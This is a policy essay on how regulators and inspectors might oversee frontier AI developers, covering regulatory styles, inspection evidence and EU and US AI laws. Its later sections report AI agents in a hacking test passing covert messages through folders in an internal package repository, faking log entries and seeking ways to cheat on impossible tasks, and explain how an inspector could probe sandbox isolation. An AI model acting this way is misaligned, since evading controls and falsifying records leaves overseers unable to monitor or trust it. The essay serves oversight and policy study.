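The FAA had too few engineers to check everything Boeing did, so their choice of what to check mattered a great deal. Inspectors at an AI developer would have to choose too, and could read its safety plans, watch its engineers prepare a dangerous test, or count the accidents afterwards.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulations by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage by telling firms which equipment or methods to use. For example, it might require dangerous tests to run on computers with no outside connection. Outcome-based regulation, which they call performance-based, intervenes at the output stage. It might require that no agent reach a computer outside the test, and let the developer decide how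 to prevent it. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to analyse its own risks and write its own plan, which it usually must also follow.

American meat inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A processor lists in a plan what could go wrong at each stage, finds the points where it can control each hazard, and sets its own limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must also check those limits at intervals it chooses, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and the records.

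### Which rule suits which industry

According to Coglianese and Lazer, outcome-based regulation works when regulators can easily measure the results they care about. Technology-based regulation works when most firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, because one requirement then fits them all. Both approaches work badly when results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. Firms in such an industry know far more about their own risks than the regulator does, and management-based regulation is meant to make them use that knowledge.

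Frontier AI development mostly fits this last description. There are only a few frontier developers and they use broadly similar methods, but a rule about containing last year's models may not suit this year's. A regulator also can't easily measure the result it cares about most, the absence of a disaster. Other kinds of rule suit parts of the work. A ban on internet connections in test environments would not need rewriting for each new model, so a technology-based rule could work there. A regulator could also measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions in a standard test. Such mixtures are common. The Department of Agriculture, for example, combines HACCP with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* in meat.

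The small number of developers would also help a regulator. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance but the United States does not, apparently because its regulator has too little money for the number of firms it covers. An AI regulator could probably afford to read all developers' plans before they took effect, if it could hire people able to judge them.

### Why firms may prefer not to plan

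A law can require firms to make a plan, to carry out any plan they make, or both. Coglianese and Lazer show that the second option can backfire. In their example, a firm thinks that studying its own processes has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less.

Now suppose the regulator will make the firm carry out any measure that the study shows would benefit the public, and there is a 10% chance that the study will find one that costs the firm $2 million and brings it no benefit. That possibility costs the firm $200,000 on average, so the study now has an expected value of minus $100,000 and the firm won't do it. An AI developer might likewise avoid a thorough review of its sandbox if the regulator could respond to the findings by making it stop testing for months and rebuild the sandbox.

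Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of the factories still carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money, while a stronger sandbox mainly protects outsiders. A law for AI developers would therefore probably have to require action as well as planning, and the regulator would have to check that a developer's analysis had not left out problems that are expensive to fix.

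### Why a clean record proves little

If disasters are rare, inspectors can learn very little about the risk from the fact that none has happened. This is a weakness of outcome-based regulation, which may seem simpler because an inspector would only have to check whether anything bad had happened.

Suppose each model release has the same small probability *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The probability of *n* releases without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* if it would give that record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so this largest value is about 3/*n*.

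A developer would therefore need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to show that the risk per release is below one in a thousand. At one major model every 110 days, the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, this would take about 900 years. Twenty releases without a disaster would take more than six years and still be consistent with a risk of about one in seven per release.

An inspector could not use a record of releases without a disaster to tell a careless developer from a careful one. A careless developer with a 1% risk of disaster per release has an 82% chance of getting through 20 releases without one, compared with 98% for a careful developer with a 0.1% risk.

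The formula is also too favourable to AI developers, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. A new model can do things its predecessors could not, so their safe releases may be weak evidence that it is safe. A developer might try to reach 3,000 sooner by counting individual test runs, but runs in the same sandbox are exposed to the same flaws. OpenAI's tests in July involved about 1,200 agents, but these were far from 1,200 independent trials of its containment, because a single flaw in an internal service could let many agents escape.

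Penalties for bad outcomes can still give a developer a reason to prevent disasters, but that reason is too weak when the harm would far exceed what the developer is worth, as in the earlier $1 trillion example.

### Near misses and tests of controls

Near misses are more common than disasters, so inspectors can learn from them sooner. When an AI agent gets through one barrier but stops at the next, it reveals a weakness in the first without harming anyone outside the company.

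But the regulator usually hears about near misses from the company itself. In Amy Edmondson's study of hospitals, better-run units recorded more errors, so a regulator that penalised developers for reporting many near misses might punish the most honest. American workplace inspectors have had a similar problem. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* explains that choosing workplaces by their injury rates alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey every rule, and misses firms that under-report injuries or have serious hazards that have not yet hurt anyone badly.

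People can also misread a near miss as proof that a system is safe. The engineers who studied the space shuttle's damaged O-rings took each safe return as a reason to fly again.

Inspectors could instead test the controls directly, for example by running 300 simulated escape attempts against a sandbox. If the sandbox stops them all, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate for attempts of that kind below about 1%. The results are more useful if a developer has two barriers. If each fails less than once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail together less than once in 10,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 30,000 attempts, but testing the barriers separately takes only 600, or 300 for each barrier.

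This calculation depends heavily on the barriers being independent. A stolen administrator's password might open both, in which case the second adds almost no protection. The test also covers only the kinds of attack the inspector thought of, and a more capable model may find others.

### Do inspections prevent harm?

The best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries in California, which the regulator had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

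The study was not quite a randomised experiment. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its sample, so they picked the comparison workplaces themselves, matching them by industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on the list. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its evidence of cause and effect as only moderate.

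The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. It covered 13,251 workplaces, many of them factories and nursing homes, with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. Only 80% of them were inspected, and those had about 4% fewer serious injuries as a result, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, or a little over $4,000 per serious injury prevented. However, if inspections did nothing, an effect this large would still appear by chance 7% of the time, slightly above the usual limit of 5%.

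These figures may be too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that an inspection in this programme led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better, for example by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries.

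The studies show that inspections probably reduce ordinary injuries by a modest amount and do little harm to business. They are less informative about frontier AI, because workplace injuries happen often enough for researchers to count them and for a regulator to predict where they will happen next, and neither is true of AI disasters. The studies also measured the effect of being inspected at all, and did not compare inspectors who read plans with inspectors who looked at results.

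### Does compulsory planning work?

Several American states passed pollution-planning laws like the one in Massachusetts. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, but the difference lasted only about six years. These factories may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them.

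Factories report their own releases, which makes these results less certain. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring can make reported pollution rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. In Massachusetts, toxic chemical use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and the state partly credited its law. But several neighbouring states without such laws also reduced their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

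The results for food safety are encouraging too, although many firms did not comply. After HACCP began, *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the kind of meat. Yet when officials examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant had not analysed its hazards fully. These plants always had inspectors present, but according to Coglianese and Lazer, the inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas. If an AI regulator had the same shortage of expertise, developers would have replaced their models long before it reviewed the plans for them.

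Losses from accidents at chemical plants fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. The federal rule requiring these plants to analyse their hazards dates only from 1992, so it can't explain the whole fall.

Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, noted that few studies had tested any of these approaches. Research since then suggests that firms with certain kinds of compliance programme break the law slightly less often and manage risk slightly better. Managers' attitudes and the firm's culture also matter, and a checklist can't create them. Firms that choose to adopt a programme may have been more careful to begin with, in which case the programme's own effect would be even smaller than these differences.

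### Cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec takes the most sceptical view of procedures. American sentencing guidelines have allowed reductions of up to 95% in the fines of companies with good compliance programmes. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec objects that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, while courts struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy a code of ethics, a training course and a hotline, and pay a smaller penalty without behaving any better. Honest companies also waste money on these features because they need them to protect themselves in court.

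Krawiec's *Organizational Misconduct* cites several large studies that found more misconduct at companies with the kinds of programme that courts reward. This suggests that courts should not treat having a programme as evidence of good behaviour. It does not show that the programmes were useless, since a company may adopt one because it has already been in trouble.

Krawiec directly challenges Arlen and Kraakman, who want lower penalties for companies that monitor their staff properly. She accepts that strict liability can discourage monitoring, but thinks rewarding companies for having a compliance programme makes matters worse, because staff can see when the programme is only for show. She would reduce the penalty only if a company proves that its controls uncovered useful information and that it used this information to discipline the people responsible. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the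 Corporation*, similarly objects to generous reductions for compliance plans that failed, and would reserve leniency for "objective conduct" that deters wrongdoing.

That approach suits deliberate misconduct better than accidents. If a developer must show that it has disciplined somebody to claim a reduction, it has a reason to find a culprit even when a badly designed system caused the accident.

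### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a document in which an organisation argues, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one is among the most demanding forms of management-based regulation, because the organisation must justify its conclusion as well as list its procedures.

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had existed for decades. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

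*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's judgement that a careful safety case would have identified the risk of fire and prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, which reduced the analysis to filling in forms.

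The case is usually told as a warning about paperwork, but it also shows the danger of relying on past outcomes. The people who wrote the safety case neglected it because they trusted the aircraft's safety record. A developer that assumed its sandbox was secure because no agent had ever escaped would be making the same mistake. The aircraft's record was also less reassuring than they thought. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes several earlier incidents that should have served as a warning.

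Haddon-Cave did not conclude that safety cases were pointless, and later told the nuclear industry in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that building one can be dull or rewarding, depending on the attitude of the people doing it. A regulator can't easily order people to have a good attitude, but it can ask them what evidence would change their minds and then look for that evidence.

### Testing whether a procedure works

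Cosmetic compliance and the Nimrod case are strong arguments against inspectors only checking that a document exists, but much weaker arguments against inspectors testing whether a procedure works. If a rule forbids running dangerous tests without verified isolation, an inspector could ask to see the rule, check the logs to see whether engineers follow it, and then try to start a test with the connection open. Only the last step would reveal a gate that fails to block the test.

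Garrett and Mitchell (2020) argue in *Testing Compliance* that companies and regulators mostly hope compliance programmes work rather than test them. They looked at what the 100 largest American companies said publicly about compliance. Almost all described extensive programmes, but few described any systematic attempt to find out whether these worked.

They think it is rational for companies and regulators to count training sessions rather than test whether a programme works. A company that runs a test may discover that it has wasted its money, and it creates evidence against itself, as it does when it monitors its staff. The staff who designed the programme may lose their reputations. Regulators also have a reason to avoid testing, because a failed test would embarrass the official who imposed the programme.

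When a company does learn what works, it may not share the lesson. Siemens, a German engineering company, pleaded guilty in a bribery case in 2008, and outside monitors then supervised its new compliance programme for four years. When journalists asked to see the monitors' reports, the US Justice Department resisted, partly because publication would give Siemens' competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. Garrett and Mitchell find it hard to see why a government would want to keep that information from other companies.

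One proposal would require companies to report how they test their programmes, while preventing opponents from using the test data against them in court. Companies in the same industry could also run tests together and share the results. Some campaigners oppose such legal protection because companies could use it to hide wrongdoing. This danger seems greater for AI because outsiders already know little about what happens inside a developer. A narrower rule could protect the results of a planned test but not the records of a real incident.

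Inspectors would also have to see the work in progress. American regulators visited fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork.

### What the choice means for the duty-holder

An organisation is responsible for its procedures, so an inspector can enforce them without working out which employee was at fault. If she finds that nothing prevents a test from starting while the environment is online, she can order the developer to fix the problem and fine it for failing to do so. After an accident, however, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the mistake. Garrett and Mitchell describe an outcome bias in enforcement, in which bad results bring investigations while good ones go unnoticed. If several engineers take the same risk and one test goes wrong, the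 engineer who ran it may therefore be the only one held responsible.

The law can avoid having to establish who was at fault by penalising the company for the outcome, as British safety law largely does. A company under public pressure may still prefer to blame an employee rather than admit that its system was badly designed.

Inspecting procedures does not fully shield individuals from blame. Haddon-Cave criticised people by name for their part in the Nimrod safety case. Some personal duties also support a company's procedures, such as a senior manager's duty to verify that they work and an engineer's duty not to falsify records. An engineer always knows whether she did the check she is signing for, even though she may be unable to tell whether a sandbox will hold a new model. Inspectors would depend on those records being honest. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of HACCP who warned that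 firms had little reason to keep honest records if employees who knew the truth had no protection for reporting it.

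## What do AI laws require, and of whom?

Legislators who regulate frontier AI have mostly chosen management-based regulation, which requires developers to write their own plans and follow them. The main laws so far are the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All of them place duties on the company and penalise it, rather than a director or an engineer, for its failures. They also influence how the company divides the work.

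| Law | Duty-holder | Main duties | Who must be named or sign | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
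| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Three contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Three contacts, and the outside auditor signs the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

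The three states use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a frontier developer is a "person" who has trained or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois define "person" to include individuals, so on a very literal reading an engineer who starts a training run might be a frontier developer. The penalties in the table would still not apply to her, because they apply only to large developers.

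### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, widespread harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft and tampering.

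Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the European Commission to fine a provider that breaks these rules "intentionally or negligently". The Act does not explain whose intention or negligence counts as the company's, but the EU's Court of Justice has addressed a similar question in data-protection law. In a 2023 case about Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, the court held that a regulator could fine a company without first tracing the breach to an identified person, and that the management need not have known about it. If the court treats the AI Act the same way, the Commission could fine a developer for a skipped safety test without identifying the person responsible.

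A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. The representative can be a company, and must give up the role if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. Article 101 sets fines for providers but not for their representatives.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further into the company's internal organisation. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. One of its commitments is to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code describes an arrangement that would satisfy this commitment:

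- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- The executives who run research and product development own the risk, and assign parts of it to the managers below them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and does not run research or products.
- An internal audit head or someone similar gives the board assurance that the system works, with outside help where appropriate.

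This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use. To avoid the low status that risk and audit staff had at banks, the Code requires companies to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible.

In the hypothetical case of the forgotten network connection, the head of research would have been responsible for the risk that an agent might escape, and the chief risk officer should have noticed that nobody was checking for it. The Code resembles Britain's regime for senior managers in finance in that it makes a company decide in advance who is responsible for what. But no regulator approves the people the company chooses under the Code, and Article 101 does not let the Commission fine them.

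### California

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects its models' weights. One of the ten is the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. A developer must therefore tell the public something about how it organises safety work, but need not name anyone. Nobody has to sign the framework, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a senior executive's signature every year.

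The law also covers models that are never released to the public. A developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. This matters because OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face attack to an internal-only research model.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that such state laws do not guarantee an adequate framework. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. And since the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to write a vague one. A promise that no dangerous test will run without an isolation check in the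 past hour is easy to enforce, unlike a promise to "take appropriate measures to isolate tests". Publication limits this problem a little, because outsiders can compare developers' promises.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified, because no injuries were reported and the damage was apparently far below the $1 billion that would make it catastrophic.

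The one remaining category that might have applied covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message channel during a test of their hacking ability. Lawyers could argue about whether this was deception and whether a hacking test is designed to elicit it. A law meant to give the state early warning should probably not leave so much doubt about the most serious known incident.

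### New York

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. If a court combined what different employees knew, as in the *Bank of New England* case, the 72 hours could start before any single employee understood what had happened. A careful developer would then need a way to combine its teams' reports quickly, though the Act does not mention one.

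A large developer must also file a disclosure statement that names a main contact, a second and a third. The main contact, who could be a junior lawyer, is responsible for receiving inquiries from the state. This duty is much weaker than those in a British banker's statement of responsibilities, because a contact only has to answer questions and faces no penalty if the company breaks the law.

The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. Legislators probably had in mind a customer or criminal who misuses a model, but the wording is broad enough to include an employee. Blaming an employee would not usually help a developer sued by an injured patient, because of vicarious liability.

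A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The department's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers already require the most senior executive and the head of information security to sign a yearly compliance statement. Officials might want something similar from AI developers, but the Act may not give them the power to require it.

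### Illinois

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois tries to provide one through audits under SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

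The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements.

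Illinois's AI law, which requires audits, comes closer than any other in America to checking whether a particular manager has real power over safety. An auditor could ask whether the responsible executive can cancel a dangerous test, and when she last did so. But the state can seek a penalty from a company for failing to have an audit, not for doing badly in one. If the auditor found that the executive had no real power, the state could seek a penalty only if this also revealed another breach, such as ignoring the framework. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days, with some redactions, so embarrassment may have more effect than the penalty.

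The only signature the Act requires is the lead auditor's on the report, so the only person who has to vouch for the company's compliance works outside the company.

Two California bills from 2025 also concerned the people who check developers. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, but an early version of the bill gave certified developers some protection against claims for injuries and property damage. Arlen and Kraakman's argument against removing all liability from companies that audit themselves would also apply to full protection from such claims. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before auditing AI systems for others, and would have allowed the public to report them for misconduct.

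### Are the penalties too small?

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and 0.005% for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The European Commission could fine the latter $600 million. New York's original penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the legislature brought them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest".

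Suppose that delaying a model to follow its own framework would cost a developer $20 million. In California, breaking the framework once would save the developer $19 million, even if the state was certain to find out.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations, which the state laws do not explain. If a developer ran 100 tests without the isolation check it had promised in its framework, a court might find one violation or 100. The maximum in California would be $1 million or $100 million. In New York it would be $1 million or, if the other 99 counted as subsequent violations, $298 million.

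Supporters of these laws consider the penalty secondary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* stresses the continuing oversight from yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports, and the internal channels for staff to give early warnings. The state laws also leave existing legal claims in place. Victims cannot sue for a breach of New York's RAISE Act itself, but an injured patient could still sue for negligence and try to use the developer's published framework as evidence of which precautions it considered necessary.

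This reply holds for duties that are easy to meet. A company that can avoid a $1 million penalty by sending an email will usually send it. The reply is weaker for a safeguard that delays a valuable model, because the company may save far more by skipping the safeguard than it risks in penalties. Unless a victim sues or the public reacts strongly, the penalty would have to rise with the company's revenue, as it does in the EU, to make much difference.

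### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws yet. New York and Illinois can't impose theirs until 2027 at the earliest, and the Commission's power to fine model providers is only a few months old.

Individuals have faced more risk under general law. Florida, which has no frontier safety statute of this kind, sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI over the marketing of ChatGPT. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names two OpenAI organisations but no executive. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Public accounts of the investigation have identified companies but no individuals.

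The FTC can act against individuals, though. In 2022 it accused Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of security failures that exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. The settlement requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company that collects data from more than 25,000 people, if he runs it or is a senior officer responsible for security. An order like this would partly solve the problem of the manager who cuts a testing schedule and then moves to a competitor, because the duty would still apply to him there.

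### The unsettled federal position

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. If a company publicly claimed to follow it and did not, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive.

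That month, senators were also negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

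A duty of care would address the main weakness of the state laws, because a developer could no longer meet its obligations by following a poor framework. It resembles the duty in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, but it is unclear who would have to prove that the steps were reasonable. The senators had published no text by mid-September. The draft would have overridden state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by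 mid-November.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, and registered outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government would find it hard to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the threatened harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and near, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need approval from a federal judge in Washington. Officials who had learned of the forbidden internet access at OpenAI in late May would have struggled to meet that test. Requiring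 a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but Anthropic would benefit from a high threshold.

These proposals also concentrate on companies, but two others would give individuals a larger role. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its framework, but does not propose a personal penalty for that officer. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Khanna's bill would probably not penalise the engineer who forgot to disconnect her test environment, depending on its wording. It might penalise an engineer who switched off the script that blocks unsafe tests, even if her manager had told her to. Other bills address prison sentences for company decision-makers and liability for hacking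 by AI agents.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These majorities will let them choose which bills get a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Any AI safety law will therefore probably need some Republican votes and Trump's signature. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will have to be reintroduced, and Republicans will lose control of the Senate committee that was due to consider the duty of care.

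One of the main disputes is over which state laws a federal law should override. Anthropic's draft would override some, including rules on outside evaluation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is reworking the act to override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Under her version, Illinois could probably keep its audit unless the federal one were at least as strict. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a weaker audit, it could remove the only American requirement that developers have an outsider check whether the manager responsible for safety has any power.

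## What could an inspector examine at an AI developer?

An inspector at an AI developer can collect three kinds of evidence: documents and decisions, how well controls work, and results. For example, an organisation chart shows little about whether a safety manager has any real power, so the inspector could read the manager's past decisions, test the safeguards the manager is responsible for, and look at what has gone wrong.

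Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that agents in hacking tests cannot reach the internet or each other. The agents need to install software during the tests, so they get it from an internal package repository like OpenAI's Artifactory, which downloads any package it does not already have. An inspector wants to check whether the developer keeps its promise.

### What the documents show

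The inspector starts with the framework, the approval for the latest test and the list of exceptions. She looks for an exception covering the package repository, and asks who granted it and whether that person knew the repository could reach the internet. If no exception is on file, perhaps nobody noticed the connection or nobody thought it needed one. Documents are usually the best evidence of who accepted a risk, which matters if the law places duties on managers.

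METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already done a review of this kind, examining Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences.

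Documents can also mislead, as the Nimrod's safety case did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. In the isolation example, the paperwork might describe the agents as fully isolated because its author mistakenly believed they were.

### Whether the controls work

Next, the inspector compares the test log with the log of isolation checks and looks for tests that ran without a check. She interviews engineers separately about how they set up a test, since a shortcut everybody uses may not be written down. She could also trigger a false alert at night and time how long staff take to pause the test.

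Then she tries to break the isolation herself by starting two harmless programs in separate sandboxes. The first requests a file with an invented name from the package repository, and the second searches the repository's stored records for that name. If the second program finds it, agents could use the repository to send each other messages.

OpenAI's agents did something very similar. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they left messages by creating folders in the repository, using only the permissions they needed to install software. The inspector's experiment would take minutes and need no AI model, but it is easier to think of after the attack than before it. The inspector therefore needs skill and time to look for weaknesses nobody has listed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part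 of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

Logs can also be false. About 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, in which the agent had run a different command from the one recorded. These fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector should therefore prefer records that the agents could not have altered.

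### What results show

Finally, an inspector can examine what happened during past tests by reading incident reports, accounts of near misses and the repository itself. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of its repository on July 20, that part held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million belonged to the agents' messages and shared files, and METR estimated from a sample that fewer than 5% of the other entries came from ordinary use. An inspector who had opened the repository a day after the messages began would probably have noticed them.

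Finding nothing would reassure her much less, since a clean record says little about rare disasters.

Model evaluations also count as results, but they only sample a model's behaviour. Users and engineers will give the model tasks the testers never tried, and a more skilled tester might draw out abilities that others missed. The tests may also be faulty. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs in the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July can't be broken into in the intended way, according to its creators. A low score could partly reflect broken tasks, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

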